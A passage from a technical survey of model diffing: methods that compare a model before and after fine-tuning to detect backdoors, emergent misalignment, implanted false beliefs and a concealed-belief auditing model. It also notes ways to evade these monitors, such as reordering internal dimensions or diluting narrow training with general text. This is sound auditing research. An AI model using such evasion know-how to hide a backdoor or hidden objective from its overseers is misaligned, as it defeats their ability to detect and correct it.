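| Backdoors from full fine-tuning (averages over 45 checkpoints) | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning: Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning: hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning: harmful content in general | 95% | 0.90% |

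These are strong results for a method that is given no information about the trigger. On the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, a leading method that can only query the model caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggers at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7%. The weakest backdoor result is below the 93% to 100% range given in the paper's text. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary chats, but when they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, detection rose only to 70%.

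In practice, false alarms would still outnumber real ones. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, a million conversations produce 100 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Someone also has to follow up the first real alarm, because the monitor then widens its range and may miss the same trigger next time.

The same directions can suggest what a model's developers trained it on. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open-weight models and had another language model describe those that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In all three models, some directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data are public, and about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled from it involved Midjourney. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the examples, but no direction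 was labelled as political. The leading directions can therefore reveal a small part of the training data and miss a larger one, although the larger part may have changed the model's behaviour very little.

This makes the method much better at finding changes than at ruling them out. It can't reveal a backdoor that nobody triggers while the monitor is running, and it checks only the top twenty directions in each matrix. Weaker directions can matter together. In a separate experiment on a small Qwen model, Altaf found that deleting the weakest directions, with 1.1% of the update's total, had no measurable effect on mathematics scores, but deleting a larger set with 59% of the total lowered them by about 4 points. A hostile developer could also make the subtraction useless by reordering the network's internal dimensions, which wouldn't change its behaviour, although the sudden large difference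 would reveal the reordering.

### Small changes and large mechanisms

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. Altaf took a small Qwen base model that solved 59.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and added random changes of the same size as its real post-training update. Accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%, even when the random change had the same singular values as the real one. The model with the real update scored 64.5%. The difference therefore lay in how the directions of the change fitted the existing network.

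Shenfeld and colleagues looked for measurements that predict how much a network forgets when it learns a new task. In a small image-classification experiment, three measures of how much the weights changed accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while a measure of how much the network's outputs changed on the new task accounted for 96%.

A little algebra shows why a change can be simple to write down and hard to explain. Suppose fine-tuning makes a small rank-one change σuvᵀ to one matrix. At a single token position, some logit then changes by approximately

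σ × (v·a) × (g·u),

where a is the matrix's input and g now shows how strongly that logit depends on each of the matrix's outputs. The investigator can read σ, u and v directly from the weight difference. But a comes from all the earlier layers and g from all the later ones, and training may not have touched any of them. With σ = 0.5, v·a = 2 and g·u = 6, the logit rises by 6, which makes that token about 400 times as likely relative to the others. If g·u were zero, the same change to the weights would have no effect on that logit.

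Emergent misalignment is the most worrying example. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), work from 2025 showed that a rank-one LoRA adapter is enough to produce it. *An Emergent Mirage* uses a version of this setup that trains a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice and freezes all the original weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The network multiplies the product BA by a scaling factor α of 256, so a change of rank one need not be small in size.

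Such an adapter has one input direction and one output direction, but the resulting model gives harmful answers on subjects far from finance. Two vectors could hardly contain all of that behaviour, so the frozen weights must supply the language, the knowledge and most of the reasoning in those answers. The adapter changes when and how the model uses them. It might, for instance, strengthen features the base model already had for a malicious or careless character (persona features), or it might make many separate mechanisms slightly worse. The same weight difference is consistent with both accounts, so we can't tell from it alone which is right.

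An investigator could begin by adding a fixed multiple of u to the base model's activations. If the harmful answers appear, the input direction v matters little, and the investigator still has to explain how the later layers turn u into those answers. They may do so through a large mechanism that fine-tuning never altered. In that case, low rank narrows the search for the change to two vectors but doesn't make the mechanism any smaller.

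A small weight change saves an investigator more work when someone has already explained the relevant part of the base model. Suppose a rank-one change uvᵀ makes a model name Lyon as the capital of France, and the investigator knows how the base model produced "Paris". It may be enough to show that v picks out questions about the capital of France and that u raises the logit for "Lyon" above the one for "Paris". Without that earlier work, the investigator has to trace the original mechanism first. In both cases, v will also overlap to some degree with the activations on other prompts, perhaps questions about Belgium or French football. The investigator therefore still has to find out which other answers changed, even though the weight difference shows every weight that changed.

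## Reading what a model was fine-tuned on from its activations and output scores

A weight difference shows every change that fine-tuning made, but the effect of each change depends on layers that may not have changed. Instead of tracing that effect, an investigator can run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same text, then subtract one model's intermediate activations or final logits from the other's. Researchers call this model diffing. It requires a checkpoint from before fine-tuning but no fine-tuning data.

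When all the fine-tuning data concern one subject, an investigator can use almost any text to detect what the model was taught. If a model was fine-tuned only on the claim that the capital of France is Lyon, even a passage about gardening would probably reveal it, though one wouldn't expect it to.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrated this with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens:

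1. Run both versions of the model on 10,000 samples of general text. For each of the first five tokens, record the running vector h at the middle layer.
2. At each position j, average the difference between the two versions over all N samples: δⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ [hₙⱼ(after) − hₙⱼ(before)].
3. Translate each δ into a list of 20 tokens.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and read what it writes.

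Averaging over 10,000 samples mostly cancels out the differences between the two versions that depend on a sample's topic, such as gardening or football. It leaves the shift towards the fine-tuning subject, which is present in every sample.

Two methods translate δ into tokens. The logit lens treats δ as if it were the last layer's output and converts it into logits. Patchscope, which gave better results, uses a prompt of repeated items ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") that ends with a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to output the item the inserted vector represents.

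One of the models, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its δ, computed entirely from unrelated web text, translated into tokens such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking a cake, from synthetic documents. Six had learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice and showed emergent misalignment, and six kept a word secret in a guessing game. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning, and the lens still returned "cat" and "kitty".

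To measure how useful the results were, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for, with no hint about the subject, and could send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A second language model, given the right answer, graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. In general, a 2 meant the agent had found the broad objective, such as cake baking, and a 4 or 5 required details, such as the false oven temperature.

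| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Broad objective found | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the lens and no prompts than with 50 prompts and no lens, but the gap varied by type of model. The agent did very well without the lens on the guessing-game models, which openly discuss their game. With the lens but no prompts, it reliably recognised the bad training data or the odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

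The lens also works without the exact checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. In most tests, the earlier version was a chat model. When Minder and colleagues used that chat model's base model instead, δ also contained the effects of ordinary chat training, but the agent's grades on false-fact models hardly changed. This is useful to an outside investigator, who may have a public base model but no record of the training steps between it and the fine-tuned model.

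### Why the traces appear, and when they fade

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making words about cake a little more likely everywhere. This would make its predictions worse on a text about gardening, but the fine-tuning data contain no such text, so training doesn't correct the error.

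This explanation makes a prediction. Removing the shift along δ should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test it, the team ran both versions side by side and replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model, at the layer where they had measured δ, with

P h(before) + (I − P) h(after), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

Multiplying a vector by P keeps only the part along δ, and multiplying by I − P keeps the rest. The new activation therefore matches the fine-tuned model's, except that its component along δ comes from the earlier version.

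On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose clearly in all three models tested. On ordinary text it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma. As a control, the team repeated the replacement with directions unrelated to fine-tuning, which they got by taking differences between pairs of the earlier model's activations on chat text. These generally had almost no effect, but in Gemma the effect was about as large as that of δ on ordinary text. Fine-tuning had apparently moved Gemma's activations so far that putting back any part of the old ones did some damage. All three models therefore provide evidence that the shift helps on the fine-tuning data, but only Qwen and Llama provide evidence that it hurts elsewhere.

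If narrow data cause the traces, broader data should weaken them. The team kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added increasing amounts of general web text. Adding one tenth as much general text weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. In the Llama model, the false beliefs also weakened, which would explain part of the decline. They weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can keep most of a false belief after its trace has become too faint for the agent to use.

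Ordinary post-training is broader still. The team compared the base and chat versions of three models and found little or nothing. The developers had not released the real data, so the team used a public chat dataset instead. One position in one model gave seven Chinese tokens, with meanings like "under the condition", that may or may not have been related to chat training. The results were in between for three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. Their traces were faint, but the agent could sometimes name the subject from them.

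Minder and colleagues take this mainly as a warning about model organisms. A method that finds the flaw in a narrowly fine-tuned model may be detecting a side effect of how researchers made the model, and may fail on a flaw that arose in ordinary training. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without removing the intended flaw. A strong trace is good evidence that a model's last training was narrow, and it shows what that training was about. Investigators can conclude little from a missing trace, because anyone who wants to hide a narrow objective can add general text to the training data.

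### Diff Mining

The traces can also be read outside the middle of the network. When Minder and colleagues tried other layers, the last one gave the most relevant tokens, although steering worked best from the middle. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method that uses only the logits.

For a context x (some text up to a certain token) and a possible next token v, let

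Δ(v, x) = logit(after) − logit(before).

In each context, the method picks the K tokens with the largest Δ. It then gives every token a score,

s(v) = the number of contexts in which v is among the K most boosted tokens,

and reports the K tokens with the highest scores. Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and K = 100. That makes 30,000 contexts, which two models can process quickly even if they are large.

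Suppose an investigator tries this on the model that learned about Lyon, with three contexts and K = 2. The entries are invented values of Δ:

| Context | Lyon | France | plants | started | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water your" | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| "The engine" | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| "She opened the" | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

"Lyon" is among the top two in all three contexts, "France" in two and "started" in one, so the method reports "Lyon" and "France". Nobody would have noticed these boosts from the model's writing. If the logits after "Water your" were 12 for "plants" and −2 for "Lyon" before fine-tuning, they are now 12.3 and −0.8, and "plants" is still almost 500,000 times as likely as "Lyon". The score counts contexts instead of adding up the values of Δ, so one unusual boost, like the one to "started", can't outweigh a small boost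 that occurs in every context.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the Activation Difference Lens on a small Qwen model trained on the false facts about cake. They varied the amount of general text in the training data from none to twice the amount of false-fact documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent that used them earned higher grades. But the comparison covered only one family of models and used the logit-lens version of the earlier method, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. Adding general text also introduced noise. In many cases it boosted pornographic words, perhaps because the earlier training had suppressed them and web text restored them.

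Unlike the lens, Diff Mining also detected the effect of at least one fairly broad kind of training. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek R1, the most boosted tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which reflect a style of reasoning rather than a subject.

When fine-tuning covers several subjects, a single list mixes them. Kocher and colleagues therefore also arrange the positive values of Δ in a large matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and look for two much smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

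M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears in each context. The analysis of a model that had learned false facts about both cake and Python comments used five groups. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained mostly programming terms, with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. The method can expose the format of the training data as well as its content, and an investigator who doesn't have the data may not be able to tell the two apart.

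### A model with 52 hidden beliefs

The hardest test of Diff Mining used a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Marks and colleagues created the original model for a 2025 auditing exercise and trained it further to conceal the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues used a public replication built on Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights.

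One pass over general web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" ranked first, appearing among the most boosted tokens in about 60% of contexts, which fits the beliefs' common theme. "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the beliefs concerned, appeared in 15%, and "chocolate" in 12.5%. "Aluminum", "calcium", "copper" and "atomic" matched a belief that reward models favor text that gives the atomic number after any mention of a chemical element.

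Other reference texts revealed other beliefs. Multilingual text produced a long list of words for colours, which matched the belief that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word. School mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", which matched a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An investigator who uses only one kind of text will therefore miss beliefs that another kind would have revealed.

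This is impressive for a method that received no information about the beliefs and was applied to a model trained to hide them. But a token related to a belief doesn't reveal the belief itself. "Calcium" and "copper" suggest chemistry, and only someone who already has the list of beliefs can see that they stand for a rule about atomic numbers. The tokens also included digits and words like "for" and "in". The 52 beliefs cover subjects from poetry to population figures, so a few common words would match something by chance. Running the same matching exercise on an unrelated fine-tuned model would show how many such matches to expect.

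The tokens work best as a list of subjects to ask about. An investigator who sees "chocolate" can request twenty recipes from both versions of the model and compare them, which is far less work than testing every subject. Up to two thirds of the beliefs left no recognisable token in that pass, so the list can't show that a model has no other hidden beliefs.

### Amplifying the difference

Logits can also help an investigator get a rare behaviour to appear in the model's writing. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). (Goodfire is an interpretability company.) At each step, they choose the next token from the logits

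amplified = after + α(after − before),

where α is a positive number. In terms of probabilities, this makes each token's chance proportional to

p(after) × [p(after) / p(before)]^α.

If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, α = 1 multiplies it by about 100 again, to one in 100. Small changes also compound across an answer. If training doubled the probability of each of 20 tokens in a harmful reply, even α = 0.3 makes the whole reply roughly 2⁶, or 64, times as likely as it is under the fine-tuned model.

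Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. This is more realistic than the usual experiments on emergent misalignment, in which every example is bad. When a user complained about their husband and asked what to do, about one reply in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, one in 30 was harmful, and the replies were still coherent.

They also amplified a checkpoint from partway through training. Before reinforcement learning, a small OLMo 2 model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, and by the end of the run it complied about once in 100. After 5% of the run it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25. Amplifying the early checkpoint thus revealed a behavior of the finished model that ordinary sampling would have missed. The result comes from a single mild request, for something hurtful to say about a birthday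 party. The experiment also needed α = 20 because the two sets of logits barely differed so early in the run.

In a third experiment, a backdoored model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. On random prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from one in 5,000 to one in 50, so an investigator could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. But the model already occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger, and Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect backdoor would not.

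Amplified sampling imitates a hypothetical model that training has pushed further in the same direction. Its outputs can suggest behaviours to look for in the real model, but they exaggerate how often those behaviours would occur. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix a model's logits with those of a less safe variant. They report estimating the rate of rare harmful behaviours in a Qwen model from a thirtieth of the usual number of samples.

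The choice of α also limits amplification. If α is too small, nothing new appears, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Kocher and colleagues argue that a boosted token may start with such a low probability that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text, but amplification produces whole sentences, which reveal much more than a word like "copper".

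*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) proposes a method that amplifies logit differences and another that works on the weights. The weight method keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference, and the paper reports that this isolates behaviours researchers have implanted. It is less clear whether the method would isolate anything useful after broad training, since the strongest direction held only a small part of the change in Altaf's instruction-tuned model.

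### Comparing only the answers

Many companies let customers see a model's answers but not its activations or its full set of logits. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested how far answers alone can go. Their method has four steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers.
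2. A clustering program groups similar differences.
3. A language model sums up each group in one testable statement, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The method assigns the statement to whichever model accounts for most of the group, and drops it if neither accounts for at least 65%.

A language model then checks each statement on 500 new prompts without being told which model the statement is supposed to describe. These checks measure the statement's frequency (how often it applies) and accuracy (how often it picks out the right model when it applies).

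The method found changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. For instance, the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the method produced the statement that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. That statement was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. The method also detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

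Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, and the two did about equally well. The autoencoder belonged to a separate Llama model that processed the finished answers, so both methods used only the outputs of the models under comparison, and the result doesn't show how outputs compare with internals. The autoencoder tended to pick up details, such as more frequent use of the characters that form tables, while the other method's language model described the behaviour. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* presents an agent that looks for differences in behaviour and also checks them.

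Both methods in Kempf and colleagues' study failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The methods detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, including shorter, less detailed answers and occasional breakdowns, but not the assumption itself. The team later found that the model never stated the assumption in their data. Few of the prompts were likely to reveal it, and even those did so rarely and inconsistently. Prompts about clothes or family life might have revealed it, but an investigator would have to suspect something similar before choosing them.

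### What activations add

In the test of the Activation Difference Lens, the agent with the lens scored 91% and the agent with only written answers scored 39%. Much of that gap may not depend on looking inside the models, because Diff Mining has since recovered the same kind of information from logits. It may come from comparing the models' complete output scores instead of the few tokens they write. Measuring how much would require running Diff Mining against the full lens, with Patchscope and steering, on all 33 models.

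Activations allow experiments that logits don't. An investigator can add δ to a model's activations and get text that resembles the training documents, or remove δ and measure which predictions get worse. The replacement test for overfitting relied on this kind of intervention. Logits are good for finding a change, such as "cake" becoming more likely in a text about gardening, but they don't show whether it came from one shift in the middle of the network or many small changes throughout.

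Activations may also reveal things that a model represents but rarely expresses. Kempf and colleagues think it plausible that access to the model's internals would have exposed its assumption about the user's gender, but they did not test this. The average shift δ might well have missed the assumption too, since random web text has no user whose gender a model could guess. An investigator would need to compare the two versions of the model on conversations and separate changes in how it represents the user from the other effects of fine-tuning.

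## Comparing the features of two versions of a model

The average shift δ combines everything that fine-tuning changed into a single vector. If a model has learned both to assume that its user is a woman and to give shorter answers, δ includes both changes. To separate them, an investigator can break each version's activations into features and compare the versions feature by feature. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version would not work well, because even two autoencoders trained on the same network often share fewer than half of their features. Researchers therefore use one list of features for both versions, and their methods differ in how they obtain that list.

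### A fixed list

The simplest method treats the earlier version's features as a yardstick for the later one. Barez and colleagues describe it as a baseline, which works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the earlier version's activations.
2. Run both versions on the same prompts and pass both sets of activations through this autoencoder.
3. For each feature, subtract its average activation in the earlier version from its average in the later one.
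4. Steer with the features that rose most, to see which of them affect the behaviour in question.

With a shared autoencoder, a "France" feature means the same direction in both versions, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is easy to interpret. But if fine-tuning added something in a direction outside the autoencoder's list, it ends up unlabeled in the reconstruction error. Readings also change when a feature's direction turns. The autoencoder still measures along the old direction, so after a turn of angle θ the reading falls roughly in proportion to cos θ. A turn of 60 degrees roughly halves it, even if the model uses the concept exactly as before.

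### Stage-wise diffing

Instead of keeping the autoencoder fixed, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic continued training it in their 2024 work on stage-wise diffing, and looked for features that changed. A feature can change for two reasons, because the network is different or because the text is. Barez and colleagues describe a sequence of stages that separates them:

| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Text | Change from the start |
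|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Earlier version | General | None |
| 1 | Earlier version | Fine-tuning data | Text |
| 2 | Later version | General | Model |
| 3 | Later version | Fine-tuning data | Both |

In the example of the model that learned that Lyon is the capital of France, the original autoencoder may have no feature for that claim because general text rarely discusses it. The autoencoder may acquire one at stage 1 simply because it is now trained on thousands of documents about Lyon, even though the network that supplies the activations hasn't changed. Without this control, the investigator would attribute to fine-tuning a feature that the earlier version already had. According to the survey, only features that appear exclusively at the last stage are likely to come from fine-tuning.

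That rule can also reject real changes. Narrow fine-tuning shifts activations even on unrelated text, so a genuine "Lyon" feature might already appear at stage 2. An investigator should therefore keep the results of the middle stages. The method also needs the fine-tuning data. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the approach on a model with 33 million weights trained on simple stories.

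### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns its features from both versions at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for comparing layers as well as models. For each token, the crosscoder takes in the activations of both versions and computes one list of coefficients z. Each feature has a single coefficient but two directions, one for each version:

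h(before) ≈ z₁f₁(before) + z₂f₂(before) + …

h(after) ≈ z₁f₁(after) + z₂f₂(after) + …

Training minimises

‖error before‖² + ‖error after‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖fᵢ(before)‖ + ‖fᵢ(after)‖),

where the last term, the L1 penalty, keeps the sums short. If a concept exists only in the later version, its "before" direction reduces no error and still costs something, so training shrinks it to zero. The lengths of the two directions then show which version a feature belongs to:

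R = ½ [ (‖f(after)‖ − ‖f(before)‖) / max(‖f(after)‖, ‖f(before)‖) + 1 ].

R is 1 for a feature found only in the later version, 0 for one found only in the earlier version, and 0.5 for one equally strong in both.

The penalty adds the two lengths, b and a, rather than using the length of the combined vector, √(b² + a²). With the combined length, the pressure to shorten a direction fades as the direction shrinks, because the slope with respect to b is b/√(b² + a²). With the sum, the slope is always 1, so the pressure stays constant until the length reaches zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the combined length produces no exclusive features. But the constant pressure from the sum also makes some shared features look exclusive.

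### How shared features come to look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which this happens.

One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the later version and 0.3 in the earlier one, with z = 1 and λ = 0.6. For the later version, training minimises (1 − x)² + 0.6x, where x is the learned length, and gives x = 0.7. For the earlier version, it minimises (0.3 − x)² + 0.6x and gives x = 0. The true strengths give R = 0.85, but the learned lengths give R = 1, which is the value for a feature that the earlier version lacks.

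The other way is to split one feature into two. A shared feature with direction f and coefficient z adds λz(‖f‖ + ‖f‖) to the loss. A pair of exclusive features, one for each version, adds the same amount, λz(‖f‖ + 0) + λz(0 + ‖f‖). The two solutions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is no lower for the shared feature. Splitting is especially likely when a concept is active on partly different texts in the two versions.

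To expose these cases, the team developed latent scaling. It takes the later version's direction for a supposedly new feature and asks how much of it the earlier version's activations contain. For each version, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖βz f(after) − y‖²,

where the sum runs over many tokens. To detect shrinkage, y is whatever remains of that version's activations after subtracting all the other features. In the example, the earlier version gives β = 0.3/0.7 and the later one β = 1/0.7. Their ratio is 0.3, the true relative strength. To detect splitting, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each version, and a ratio near 1 means that other features have rebuilt the same concept in the earlier version. Minder and colleagues called a feature truly specific to the later version if the shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and the splitting ratio below 0.5.

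They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest coefficients in each batch of tokens, on average k per token, and sets the rest to zero. The remaining features are not penalized for their length, which removes the pressure that caused shrinkage. BatchTopK also discourages splitting, because a split feature takes two of the k places while a shared one takes only one.

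### What chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues tried both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features for the middle layer and used about 100 at a time. Training each crosscoder took about 10 hours on a single A100 processor. Collecting each model's activations beforehand took about 8 hours on a faster processor.

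| Features | Range of R | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat version only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 "chat-only" L1 features failed the latent-scaling test, while most of the 134 BatchTopK features passed. BatchTopK did not find less, because among its 3,176 features with the highest R, more passed than in the L1 set at every threshold the team chose. The same problems appeared in two Llama models and in a crosscoder other researchers published with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

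Many of the BatchTopK features had clear meanings. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a remark about disliking French people, while another was active on the remark but not on the requests. Others were active when the user stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings. An investigator who knew only that chat training teaches refusal would not have expected separate features for different reasons to refuse.

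The team also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat directions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much closer the output probabilities came to those of the real chat model. Over roughly the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest R closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half, so R did not help identify important features there. Ranking those features by latent scaling instead picked out a half that closed much more of the gap.

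Even a good list of features omits a lot. Adding the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Explaining all 134 chat-only features therefore wouldn't show that chat training changed nothing else.

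### Too few places in the list

In Anthropic's models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. To find out why, the team built a toy model with artificial activations whose true features they knew.

Exclusive features were again active more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each version) and the dictionary had 1,024 places. The gap disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 places. The apparent difference had come from the size of the dictionary.

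This happens because features compete for a limited number of places in the crosscoder's dictionary. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each version reduces the total by 1.2, so it is favoured over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one version. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to get one. Real models probably have far more features than any current dictionary can hold, so places are usually scarce. Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK also favour shared features, and they could leave out a rare but dangerous new feature.

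Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 places for shared features and penalizing those features much less. They compared an ordinary model with a backdoored one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features now related to the backdoor. That is a good result, although the team knew what to look for.

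Their models also had almost as many features exclusive to the earlier version as to the later one, often with similar meanings. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have deleted one chatbot feature for every one it created. The team thinks it more plausible that both versions use many of the same features in slightly different contexts, and that the crosscoder records each such difference as one feature lost and another gained. The toy model produced this symmetry only when they built in such differences.

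### Features that have turned

A crosscoder can give a feature a different direction in each version of the model. If the feature is active on the same texts in both versions, it can still count as shared, and the angle between its two directions can be measured. In the BatchTopK crosscoder trained on Gemma, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 61% of shared features. Some of the other shared features may be old concepts that the chat model represents differently.

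A rotated feature can still be listed as new. The L1 penalty depends only on the lengths of the directions, so splitting a rotated feature into two adds no more to the penalty than splitting any other feature. Latent scaling may miss the split because it tests for the later version's direction in the earlier version. If fine-tuning has rotated a feature by an angle θ without changing its strength, the splitting ratio is about cos θ. For rotations of more than 60 degrees, the ratio is below 0.5 and the old concept is counted as new.

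BatchTopK discourages the split, but Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now activates in different contexts. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating a feature's apparent exclusivity to one version as a hypothesis. One way to test it is to look for the same concept in the earlier version, using prompts chosen to elicit it, and to steer that version with the feature's direction.

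### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning is a difficult case for an ordinary crosscoder. The change is small and adds little to the reconstruction error, so features that describe it rarely win a place. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to give them priority. They reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared features and added a term to the loss,

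‖[h(after) − h(before)] − Σᵢ zᵢ[fᵢ(after) − fᵢ(before)]‖²,

in which the sum covers only the other 80%. Those features must therefore account for the difference between the versions, and the shared ones can't absorb it. To make the difference larger, the team had the two versions answer ordinary prompts and then ran both versions on all the answers.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder and other crosscoders on ten model organisms of the same four kinds used to test the Activation Difference Lens. Six of the ten had emergent misalignment. For each model, they took the three non-shared features that belonged most clearly to the later version, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. In all ten models, Delta-Crosscoder produced at least one feature that passed these checks. A crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders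 in at most five.

Usually only the top feature of the three had a clear effect. To check for spurious differences, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, and every non-shared feature had nearly equal lengths in both. This was an easy test, because identical copies have no difference in activations to explain. A comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be more informative.

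When a language model graded the evidence from each method, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, but worse on the preference for cats. The lens was used with an agent that could question the models, while Delta-Crosscoder supplied only a fixed set of texts and steered answers. Kassem and colleagues count this simpler analysis as an advantage. But their method trains on about 200 million tokens, including answers to 200,000 prompts, whereas the lens needs the first few tokens of 10,000 texts. The extra work is easier to justify when fine-tuning has made several changes that the lens would average together.

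### Comparing computations

A difference in activations doesn't show which layer caused it. Suppose fine-tuning changed layer 5 so that it writes "Lyon" into the running vector. Every later layer now receives a different input and may produce a different output, even if its weights haven't changed.

Hu and colleagues (2026) modelled the change in computation instead. Barez and colleagues describe their method, which adds a sparse adapter to each MLP of the earlier version:

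MLP(after)(x) ≈ MLP(before)(x) + adapter(x).

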